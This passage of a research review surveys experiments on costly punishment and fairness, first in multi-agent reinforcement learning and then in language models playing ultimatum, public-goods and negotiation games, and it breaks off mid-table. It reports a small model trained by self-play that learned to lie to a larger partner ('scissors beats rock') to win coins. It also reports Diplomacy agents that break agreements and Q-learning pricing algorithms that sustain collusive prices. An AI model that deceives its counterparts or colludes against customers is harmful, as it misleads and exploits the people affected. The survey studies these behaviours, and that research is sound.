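Köster and colleagues decided in advance what counted as an offence, but Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) left that to the agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. In one of their two games, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half got twice as much from green. They all did better if the group settled on one colour, but each agent preferred eating to planting.

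Agents could zap one another. The first hit froze the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards removed it for another 25 and deducted 10 points. The attacker lost only the time it took to fire. Agents also changed colour according to what they had last planted, or turned grey after eating, so others could see who had been planting and what.

The designers then added a public record of each time one agent could have zapped another, and whether it did. Each agent trained a neural network on this record to predict what the group would punish. The agent received a bonus for zapping when its network predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it didn't. The agents learned what to punish, but the designers built in the incentive to punish what the group punished.

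Groups with this addition were more likely to settle on a single colour, and they earned more than groups of ordinary learners even after subtracting the harm zaps caused. Small accidents early in training could decide the colour. Some groups settled on blue, which was no agent's favourite, because they had happened to plant blue early and punish agents that didn't plant at all.

In this game, ordinary learners zapped each other about as often as the norm-following agents did. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that agents also have a selfish reason to zap, since a frozen rival can't eat the nearest berries. To measure punishment, an experimenter therefore has to check whether agents zap free-riders more than they zap others, rather than just count zaps.

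The norms also depended on stopping the prediction network's training after 50 million steps. Without this, the group's earnings rose early and then fell back. Vinitsky and colleagues aren't sure why. One possible explanation they suggest is that once an offence disappears, the network gets no more examples of it and stops predicting that the group will punish it, so the offence can return.

The earlier argument that rare low offers preserve a responder's willingness to refuse is less certain for neural networks. An agent that keeps a separate number for each situation doesn't change its reply to offers it never meets, but a neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so training on common ones can alter its response to rare ones. The network could therefore lose its willingness to punish without learning that punishing reduces its own reward. It could presumably also become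 willing to punish by the same kind of accident.

### Punishing at a small loss or a small profit

Dasgupta and Musolesi ran the most direct test of whether agents learn to punish at a loss. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for ten rounds at a time. They used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment) or, in other versions, someone from another pair (third-party punishment).

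An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target was a defector, the punisher received 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

The researchers also gave every agent a public reputation score. Cooperating raised it by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In some versions, agents used these scores to choose their partners, and popular agents played more games. A punisher might therefore earn back its loss by attracting partners.

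When agents lost 3 points overall by punishing a defector, they never learned to do it, with or without a choice of partners, and cooperation failed. Reputation didn't make up for the loss. When they gained 2 points overall by punishing, agents reached high cooperation in every version of the experiment.

This is good evidence that reputation doesn't automatically solve the second-order free-rider problem, but the form of punishment that lost out was unusually demanding. An agent gave up 3 points to take 3 from a defector, whereas Fehr and Gächter's subjects could take three times what they gave up. Any benefit from reputation was also late and indirect, since agents chose partners only once every ten rounds. The network that controlled punishment received the two players' last moves as input, but not anyone's reputation. The researchers had tried including reputations, and cooperation suffered.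 The result might have been different if punishers could take more for each point they gave up, or if reputation brought benefits sooner.

In the profitable version, agents that could punish only their own partners at first punished many cooperators. This discouraged cooperation, which rose sharply only after about 350 of the 2,000 training episodes. Third-party punishers did better early on, and groups with both kinds of punishment reached the highest cooperation in the shortest time.

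However, the groups with both kinds of punishment, which cooperated the most, earned the least because they had twice as many chances to lose reward through misdirected punishment. Groups with only direct punishment cooperated slightly less in the end but earned the most, since they had largely stopped punishing.

Agents that punish cooperators probably do so for different reasons than the people in Athens and Muscat who punished high contributors. Some of those people may have wanted revenge, whereas the agents mostly punished cooperators before they had learned whom they would benefit from punishing.

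### Refusing to help

Groups can also discipline members by withdrawing help, which costs nothing. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studied 50 Q-learners, split into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. The agents took turns deciding whether to give up 1 point so that another agent would gain 10, and they could see whether the recipient belonged to their own group. The designers supplied a rule that gave each agent a good or bad reputation depending on whom it helped.

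Under a rule called stern judging, an agent gets a good reputation by helping agents with a good reputation and refusing to help those with a bad one. Doing the opposite in either case gives it a bad reputation. With this rule, the agents learned to cooperate at high rates, and the two groups earned similar amounts. When the designers used stern judging within groups but a simpler rule between them, often only the majority benefited.

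Refusing to help saves an agent a point, so it isn't costly punishment. Stern judging also removes the temptation to leave sanctions to others, because an agent that helps a bad recipient damages its own reputation. The learning rule also made it easy to learn that good behaviour brings help later, because an agent that received a gift credited the 10 points to its own most recent decision to help or refuse.

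These details seem to matter. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe an earlier study in which Q-learners with a central reputation system failed to cooperate. Pairs of Q-learners can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without reputations if they value both past experience and future rewards, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. They do this by repeating a move that worked and changing one that didn't, which again doesn't involve giving up reward to harm anyone.

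| Study and version | Direct effect on the punisher | Effect on the target | What the designers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, ordinary learners | −1 | −50 | nothing further | poor outcomes in both games |
| Hughes and colleagues, envious agents | −1 | −50 | dislike of being behind; view of others' recent rewards | one agent could police Harvest; no help in Cleanup |
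| Köster and colleagues, no rules | −20 | −35 | nothing further | agents gave up punishing |
| Köster and colleagues, with rules | +15 if the target is an offender | −35 | rules, marks on offenders and a bounty | agents punished offenders, then obeyed the rules |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | lost time | frozen, then −10 for a second hit | public record; bonus for siding with the group | shared norms, some for a colour that was nobody's favourite |
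| Dasgupta and Musolesi, losing version | −3 if the target defected | −3 | reputations, sometimes a choice of partners | agents did not learn to punish |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, profitable version | +2 if the target defected | −3 | the same, plus a larger bounty | agents punished defectors and mostly cooperated |
| Smit and Santos, stern judging | saves 1 | misses a gift of 10 | rule for assigning reputations | high cooperation, similar earnings for both groups |

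None of these experiments produced agents that kept giving up reward to punish offenders without a built-in motive to do so. Work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't seem to offer a clear example either, although a study that reports only how often agents cooperated could contain one. The experiments also leave a large gap, because the only agents that faced a real dilemma, could punish at very little loss to themselves and had no added motive were the ordinary learners that Hughes and colleagues and Vinitsky and colleagues trained for comparison. Those learners may have done poorly because their learning method couldn't link punishing to benefits that came much later.

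### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate non-binding alliances. Kramár and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, built some agents that could agree to restrict their moves, and others that made such agreements but broke them when that was to their advantage. The agents that broke agreements did better than the honest negotiators.

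The researchers then designed two responses to cheating. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had cheated them. Others spent the rest of the game trying to damage the cheat's position, even if this somewhat weakened their own. Both responses made cheating less attractive, the second much more so. When the researchers let the cheats adapt to the second response, the cheats kept more than 99 per cent of their agreements and broke the rest mostly late in the game, when the victim had little time left to retaliate.

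This clearly shows that a grudge can be useful, but the designers built the grudge into the agents. Kramár and colleagues also recognise that agents may have an incentive to stop sanctioning when it is costly, which could gradually erode cooperation. Players who never cheat benefit from the deterrent whether or not they help maintain it, so the second-order free-rider problem returns once sanctioning becomes a choice.

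### Price wars without a sense of fairness

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found behavior much closer to punishment that emerges by itself. They had simple Q-learners repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each algorithm remembered the previous round's prices and received only its own profit as reward. It could not communicate and had no preference for fairness.

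The algorithms usually settled on prices well above the competitive level and earned most of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. The researchers then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both returned to the old high prices over the next few rounds. On average, the algorithm that had cut its price first lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

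With two sellers there is nobody else to do the punishing, and the seller that retaliates gets the benefit when prices recover. The second-order free-rider problem therefore doesn't arise. With three or four sellers, prices stayed above the competitive level but profits were lower, as one would expect if discipline is harder to maintain in a larger group. (Other models of collusion also predict lower profits with more sellers.)

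It is less clear that the retaliation is costly. Suppose ten customers buy from the cheaper of two shops and split equally between them if the prices match. With a profit of 4 per sale, each shop earns 20. If one shop lowers its price and makes 3 per sale, it earns 30 and the other earns nothing. If the second shop matches the cut, it earns 15 in the next round. That is less than the 20 it earned before the price war, but more than the nothing it would earn by ignoring the cut.

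Answering a price cut with another cut can therefore increase a shop's profit immediately, much like defecting against a partner who is about to defect. If the shops choose whole numbers, the second shop's best immediate reply is to undercut in turn, earning 2 per sale and 20 in total. Dropping to 1 would clearly be punishing at a cost, because the shop would earn only 10. A price war counts as costly punishment only to the extent that the retaliating seller goes below the price that would earn it most in that round. The same is true in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the products differ and a shop with the higher price keeps some customers.

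Critics have raised the more basic objection that the algorithms may have failed to learn to compete. Q-learners experiment a lot at first and less as training goes on. If they stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable, they can get stuck at high prices even when no threat of punishment deters undercutting. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, attributed the high prices they found to this kind of poor exploration rather than to clever strategies.

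Calvano and colleagues reply by pointing to the price wars. Algorithms that were merely stuck would not be expected to respond to a price cut with another and then return to high prices together. Prices were also lower when the algorithms gave little weight to future profits, as expected if the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high. In a later paper, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), the same researchers accepted that learners sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible, and examined how the amount and type of exploration affect whether high prices come from genuine collusion.

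The reply is fairly strong for the original experiment, but a price cut after a forced deviation isn't conclusive on its own. Once the algorithms have settled, they rarely see a deviation, so they may estimate poorly what to do after one, and their response may be partly arbitrary. When prices are close to the monopoly level, most of the other prices an algorithm can choose are lower, so even an arbitrary response will often look like retaliation. A researcher could check this by forcing one algorithm to raise its price instead. If the other also reacts with a sharp cut, followed by the same gradual recovery, the original price war is weaker evidence of punishment.

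## How do language models treat unfair offers before any training against each other?

Before any training against other agents, some language models refuse low offers and others accept almost anything. Many change their answer when the prompt changes. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing, which presumably includes many descriptions of the ultimatum game. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and be helpful. It could learn to refuse low offers at either stage.

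Aher, Arriaga and Kalai ran an early test in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022). They had models play a responder who is offered between 0 and 10 by a proposer, and varied the players' titles and surnames. The smaller models accepted unfair offers as often as fair ones.

More recent models differ from one another. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, varied the size of the sum and whether the model was told its opponent was a human or an AI. They found three kinds of play, also described in the Becker Friedman Institute's brief of the same name (2026). Some models keep as much as possible when proposing and accept tiny amounts when responding, as classical theory predicts. Some reject low offers, as people do. In the third kind, proposers give away considerably more than half. Araujo and Uhlig trace these offers to the risk of refusal,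 which they find puzzling. People almost always accept an even split, so offering more does little to reduce that risk.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten leading models as proposers, using the high-stakes design from the Indian villages. Five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. The other five apparently didn't adjust their offers to the risk of refusal. Four of the ten were consistently more generous than people.

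### Refusing more when sad

*Sparks of Rationality* tests responders more systematically. The models included Qwen3 and Olmo 3, both from 2025, and Llama 3.1 from 2024. They faced every whole-dollar offer below half in pots of $5 to $15, 47 splits in all, and answered each with one word, ACCEPT or REJECT. The researchers used several prompt wordings, some of which told the model to maximise its payoff.

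They also tried to give the models emotions, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's internal activity while it produces its answer. Sad or disgusted people refuse unfair offers more often than people in a neutral mood, and so did most of the models. In one version of Olmo 3, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, the effect was weaker or went in the wrong direction.

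The study reports these results as differences from a neutral prompt, in standard deviations. They are good evidence that emotional prompts change how often models refuse offers, but they don't establish how often models refuse without such prompts. The researchers also suggest the effect may be so consistent across models because their training data describes it.

The models' written reasoning somewhat supports that suggestion. When the prompt supplied the emotion, the models reasoned in a calm tone about what someone in that mood ought to choose. Steering made the reasoning itself sound emotional. Across the study's tasks, steering had smaller and less reliable effects than prompting, but they were closer to the human pattern.

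### Fitting an inequity-averse responder

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) estimated Fehr and Schmidt's weights for Gemma-7B, a small Google model from 2024. The model played both roles, with pools of 2 to 10 units and 100 runs of each configuration. The paper estimated *a*, the weight on being behind, from the lowest offer that the responder accepted more than half the time, and *b*, the weight on being ahead, from the proposer's average offer.

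Gemma's reported aversion to being behind (*a*) is 0.454, and its reported aversion to being ahead (*b*) is 0.542. The typical human values given for comparison are 0.6 to 1.0 for *a* and 0.2 to 0.3 for *b*. On these figures, Gemma minds being ahead more than being behind, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that people never do.

However, the published estimate of *a* makes Gemma look readier to punish than it was. Gemma's threshold was close to 1 unit, so it accepted almost any positive offer. A responder with *a* = 0.454 would need 0.454/(1 + 0.908), or 24 per cent of the sum, so it would refuse both 1 and 2 units out of 10. Accepting 1 out of 10 means that *a* is at most 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125. The higher estimate may come from the smaller pools, where accepting 1 unit puts a looser limit on *a*. In a pool of 4, for example, it means only that *a* is at most 0.5.

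The estimate of *b* isn't very informative either. Any value above one half implies an even split, so 0.542 shows little more than that Gemma made nearly even offers, which the risk of refusal could also explain. Researchers could test this by having the same model play the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse.

Gemma's answers also seemed to depend on whether it was given a name, which should not matter. When the researchers told the model that it was Joseph or Kelly, its threshold was about 1.5 units. The two names gave almost the same result, so the gender they implied seems to have mattered less than having a name.

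### What changes inside a model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of fair behaviour inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, instead of inferring it from offers. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4 per cent of the money under a neutral prompt, compared with about 28 per cent for people. It gave 22.1 per cent when the prompt called it a selfish decision maker.

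The researchers compared the model's internal activity under a "generous" and a "selfish" prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. They selected 2,048 features, about 0.02 per cent of the total, that differed strongly and consistently between the two prompts. Some of these features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, and others did the same for "zero" and "minimal".

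To test whether the features affected the model's choices, the researchers kept the generous prompt but set some features to their values from the selfish one. Doing this to the features most associated with multi-step reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing it to an equal number of features that the researchers had not linked to any type of task reduced giving by only 0.6 points.

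Zhang and colleagues then combined the differences into a single steering adjustment and tried it in other games. Steering the model towards generosity raised both its offers in the ultimatum game and the lowest offer it would accept. The steering hardly changed the model's answers to three number puzzles, so it wasn't simply making the model produce larger numbers.

After the adjustment, the model demanded more as a responder, which suggests that the features have more to do with equal splits than with altruism. If the model had only become kinder, it should have been easier to satisfy. Similarly, human populations that give more tend to punish unfairness more. But the evidence comes from one small model. The other social settings were also all well-known laboratory games, so the features could represent either a general idea of fairness or what people typically do in such experiments.

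### Choosing a group that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let models punish each other in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in its group's pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally.

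Members of the sanctioning group got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend. Each token spent either added 1 to another member's payoff or subtracted 3 from it. The agents received new labels every round, so they could not track a particular free-rider. A punisher could still benefit if the group contributed more afterwards.

The study included reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The models date from 2024 and January 2025, and the human figures come from an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006).

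| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
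| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Developers' efforts to make models helpful may explain this preference for rewards. The ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't show how much punishment took place, because one punishment and two rewards give the same ratio as a hundred and two hundred. Llama matched the human level of contributions with hardly any punishment. It still contributed 18.8 tokens in a run where punishment removed only 1 token instead of 3, so fear of punishment probably didn't keep its contributions high.

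The first four models in the table, which were not reasoning models, contributed more than the others. O1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, and some of its responses included the argument that free-riding would maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation.

Their results support that cautious conclusion better than they support the paper's title. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the others came from three different companies, so the two sets may differ in much more than reasoning. O3-mini was the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with each increase. The average at the highest level comes from a single run, but one would expect contributions to fall with more effort if reasoning itself made models selfish.

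Comparing related models with and without reasoning isolates its effect better. Li and Shirado did this for cooperation and punishment in the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). They associate giving with quick answers and greed with longer reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* also compared models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning brought their choices between gambles closer to maximising expected value. A model that also maximised expected value when responding to a single low offer would accept it.

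Akata and colleagues studied repeated games in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). Models may also retaliate in such games, but answering defection with defection isn't costly punishment.

### A fairness norm or a famous experiment?

A model that refuses $2 out of $10 may be applying a norm of fairness it learned from human writing, or it may recognise the ultimatum game and repeat what people did in it. Negotiations that don't resemble the experiment can help distinguish these explanations, because a model with a general norm should still refuse unfair offers, while one that only repeats a known result may not.

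Many prompts make the game easy to recognize. The responder's instructions in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) begin with the game's name in capital letters. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg raised the same worry about a different experiment, in which groups of models appeared to develop shared conventions. They argue that the outcome would look the same if the models had merely read about such experiments. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (2025), Ferraz, Olah and colleagues gave models dark personality traits before the ultimatum game, and concluded that the resulting behaviour reflected regularities in how models respond to prompts rather than genuine motives.

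Recitation can't fully explain how models behave, because they fail to reproduce some equally famous results. People usually want more money to give up a mug they own than they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, the small Qwen3-4B model did the reverse with mugs and similar items, asking for $5.17 on average to sell but willing to pay $7.89 to buy. It also showed little sign of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

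The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness may have made the model reluctant to demand a high price. The same reluctance could explain why models make generous offers. It explains refusals less well, because a refusal leaves the other player with nothing.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested the two readings more directly. He ran twelve open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, through the ultimatum game and several others. Some versions changed the cover story and the action labels, and others also changed the numbers. In the most revealing version, a responder who refused an offer received 40 points out of a possible 100 instead of nothing. He presented responders with nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points, with and without this payment, so the results didn't depend on what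 the models offered as proposers.

A selfish responder should accept every offer in the ordinary game, but refuse anything below 40 when refusing pays 40. A responder that simply repeated the usual human result would still accept 37, even though refusing would earn it more.

Only one model set its threshold at 40, the level the payments required. It was the only model in the group trained to reason, a smaller system based on DeepSeek's R1, and it completed only some of the experiments. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way towards 40, and two moved theirs away from it. Three never developed a threshold. Another had none in the ordinary game but developed one when refusing paid, and set it at the usual human level instead of 40. This last model's behaviour looks most like recitation of the human result, while the three models without a threshold show neither a fairness norm nor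 a memory of that result.

The models that moved part of the way are harder to interpret, because 40 is sure to be the correct threshold only for a selfish player. It can also be correct for a responder who dislikes inequality. For example, a responder might have Fehr and Schmidt weights of *a* = 0.5 for being behind and *b* = 0.25 for being ahead. In the ordinary game, she needs at least 25 points. If refusing pays her 40 and the proposer still gets nothing, she ends up 40 points ahead, so refusing is worth 40 − 0.25 × 40 = 30 to her. Accepting an offer of 40 leaves her 20 points behind, so it is worth 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30. Her threshold therefore moves from 25 to 40.

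Her threshold would be 35 if *b* were 0.5 and 45 if *b* were 0. A model whose threshold didn't reach 40 could therefore still have a consistent concern for fairness. But the formula predicts that being paid to refuse raises everyone's threshold, so it can't explain the two models whose thresholds fell.

Bin Tareaf also measured how much the presentation of the games mattered. Presenting the same information in a different form affected the models' behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content, such as a selfish persona or moral language, did so in 56 of 111. One change of form, swapping the order of the two actions, still made one model cooperate 58 percentage points less often.

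Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made a similar check by describing their game as a community project, without changing the payoffs. Llama contributed as much as before, but o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent of its decisions. The researchers consider both models' behaviour largely stable, since o1-mini still cooperated much less than Llama. That is still a large drop for a change of wording, though they ran the check only once.

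Models also resemble people more at the beginning of a game than at the end. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of eleven models started with contributions close to the human average, but none matched the level people reach by the end. A model could have learned that people start by giving about half without having the dispositions that make people give less later.

These results don't support either reading for language models in general. Llama-3.1-8B plausibly has a general idea of fairness, because the same internal adjustment affected its behaviour in several games. Some of Bin Tareaf's models were too inconsistent to fit either reading. The detailed results also come from models released in 2024 and 2025, many of them small, and may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that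 cooperation differs between companies and between generations of models, which is another reason for caution.

### The four tests on language models

Researchers have often tested whether language models refuse low offers, and a single-encounter test takes little extra work. The refusals in *Sparks of Rationality* were not strategic, because each prompt described a single game and the models didn't learn from the outcome.

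There is much less evidence on whether models respond to intentions. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher varied what else the proposer could have offered in their experiment with people, but none of these experiments did. Araujo and Uhlig varied whether the opponent was a human or an AI, but it isn't obvious which response would be human-like. Blount's subjects accepted lower offers from a random device than from a self-interested person. Yet Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found that people consider it more appropriate to refuse an offer from a language model than the same offer from a human.

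These studies don't test costly punishment by third parties either. The punishers in *Corrupted by Reasoning* belonged to the group, so they could gain if others contributed more. In another part of *Sparks of Rationality*, models judged short legal cases. Qwen3 recommended harsher punishment when the researchers induced anger in it, but it didn't have to give anything up to punish.

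## What does training language models against each other do to their bargaining?

Language models that train against each other for their own reward usually become greedier. They can also learn to retaliate against a greedy partner, but in the clearest example the researchers changed the training method to make this happen. It is harder to tell whether training makes models unwilling to refuse low offers, because some experiments give them no way to refuse and others make refusing unprofitable from the start.

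These experiments still come closer to Clifton's question than tests of untrained models, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training.

### How GRPO works

The studies below all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method introduced in 2024 to improve models' mathematical reasoning. Policy-gradient methods change a model's weights directly to make rewarded behaviour more likely, whereas Q-learning estimates how much each action is worth.

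The model plays the same game several times from the same starting point. It chooses its words partly at random, so the runs turn out differently. Each run earns a reward *R*, and its advantage *A* measures how well it did compared with the group:

*A* = (*R* − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The training program then changes the weights in proportion to the average, over all runs, of

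*A* · ∇ log *π*(*y*).

Here *y* is what the model wrote in a run, *π*(*y*) is the probability that the model writes *y*, and ∇ log *π*(*y*) is the direction to move the weights to make *y* more likely. The update makes text from better-than-average runs more likely and text from worse runs less likely. Most versions also limit the size of each step and add a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

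Suppose a model faces an offer of 1 in the four-unit ultimatum game and accepts it in six runs out of eight. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Accepting therefore has an advantage of 0.58 and refusing −1.73, so the update makes refusing less likely. But if the model refuses in all eight runs, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from the offer. A firm habit of refusing could therefore survive this training longer than a weak one.

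GRPO also credits the reward from a game only to what the model wrote in that game. If a refusal leads the partner to make better offers after its next update, the model gets no credit for the improvement. Refusing can still increase the model's reward within a negotiation that has several rounds.

### Greedy play in three games

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by self-play, using independent learning.

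The models played three ten-round games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and the actions relabelled A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In another, called Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls without talking, and each knew what the items were worth to the other.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. The players exchange messages, then each says how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. The hands and requests become public after each round.

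The players earn the most points in total if they tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That player gets 100 points and the other gets none, so each averages 50 as the hands change. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five. Those five are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained greedy agents, which earned 27.5 points each per round when they played each other. They also trained cooperators by rewarding each agent for the pair's total points, and these earned 49.9 each when paired together. When a cooperator played a greedy agent, the cooperator earned 17.5 and the greedy agent 50.6. A greedy agent therefore earns only 0.7 points more than a cooperator would against a cooperative partner, but 10 points more against a greedy one.

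Under independent learning, every model family ended up earning what greedy players earn in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model earned more than that at first, then drifted towards defection. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back, while Llama and Gemma started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents described their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins.

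A model trained against a partner that didn't adapt also learned to gain by lying. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. In some games it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this.

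### A training rule that produces reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for the partner's learning by assuming that the partner repeats actions that have benefited it. An agent can therefore encourage helpful behaviour by making it profitable for the partner and discourage harmful behaviour by making it unprofitable.

Each round now has its own advantage, based on the rewards from that round onwards. When the training program updates agent 1, it replaces the agent's advantage in round *t* with

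*A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* · *A*₂(*t*) · [*γA*₁(*t* − 1) + *γ*²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …].

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two agents' advantages, *γ* is the discount factor, and *β* sets the strength of the added term. The square bracket measures how well agent 1 has been doing, with recent rounds counting most. The term reinforces actions that help agent 2 if agent 1 has done well, and actions that hurt agent 2 if agent 1 has done badly.

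For example, suppose *β* is 0.5, *γ* is 0.9, and agent 1's only previous advantage was −2 because its partner defected. The bracket is then −1.8, and multiplying it by *βγ* gives −0.81. Agent 1 now earns an extra 0.81 of credit for an action that leaves its partner 1 point worse off than usual.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way eight times, against a mix of current and past copies of itself. The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

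| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | another of its kind | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Cooperator | greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost only a little against greedy agents. An agent that cooperated in the first round and was greedy in the other nine would average 27.25 against 30, which is close to the actual result. The Advantage Alignment agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, so their behaviour wasn't purely reciprocal.

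Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46 against agents trained the same way, not far below the cooperators' score. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a technical mismatch in training that degraded the models' language. The method also failed in all three runs with Olmo 3, whose output became malformed, though the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model.

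Without the added term, but with everything else unchanged, the agents became greedy in every run, which is good evidence that the term produced the cooperation. A fixed Advantage Alignment agent could also teach an independent learner to cooperate, because cooperating was the learner's best reply. Nobandegani and colleagues' proposers had similarly learned to make fair offers to a responder that refused unfair ones.

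### Costly punishment or withdrawn cooperation?

The agents' retaliation looks like tit-for-tat. In one game, an agent answered a greedy request with a greedy request of its own and went back to cooperating after its partner did. Retaliating this way doesn't lower the agent's payoff in that round.

Defecting always scores higher than cooperating within a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and greed has the same advantage in Trust-and-Split. An agent with the losing hand retaliates by asking for all ten coins instead of none. If its partner also asks for all ten, the agent gains 5 points and its partner loses 50.

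The agents are therefore withdrawing cooperation, not using costly punishment. These games don't allow costly punishment, because no action lowers both players' payoffs. Players also can't reject a split, since anyone who asks for coins always gets some under the sharing rule.

Advantage Alignment could in principle teach costly punishment in a different game. In the example above, suppose an action takes 1 point from the agent and 2 from its partner. The agent's credit would be −1 + 0.81 × 2 = 0.62, so training would make the action more likely. A repeated ultimatum game would be a natural place to test this. But a single ultimatum game has no earlier rounds, so the bracket is zero and the method would not encourage refusals. An agent could refuse a stranger's one-time offer only if it carried over the habit from repeated games.

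The strength of the term, *β*, also has to be chosen carefully. Piche and colleagues found that if *β* is too large, agents can increase the term by doing badly themselves.

### Haggling over groceries

Models negotiating over a price can walk away without a deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models haggle over rice, soap, tinned tuna and other cheap goods. The seller has a minimum price, which is what it could get elsewhere, and the buyer has a maximum, which is what it would have to pay elsewhere. In each round, both send a message and name a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices. If they never agree, both get zero.

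The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so every negotiation had a surplus to divide. If the seller's limit is $1 and the buyer's is $2, for example, the surplus is $1 and the Nash bargaining solution is a price of $1.50.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues started with five untrained models and varied who knew the other side's limit. Classical theory predicts that a bargainer who knows both limits can take most of the surplus from one who doesn't, but the models did the opposite.

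| Model | Buyer's share when both know both limits | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
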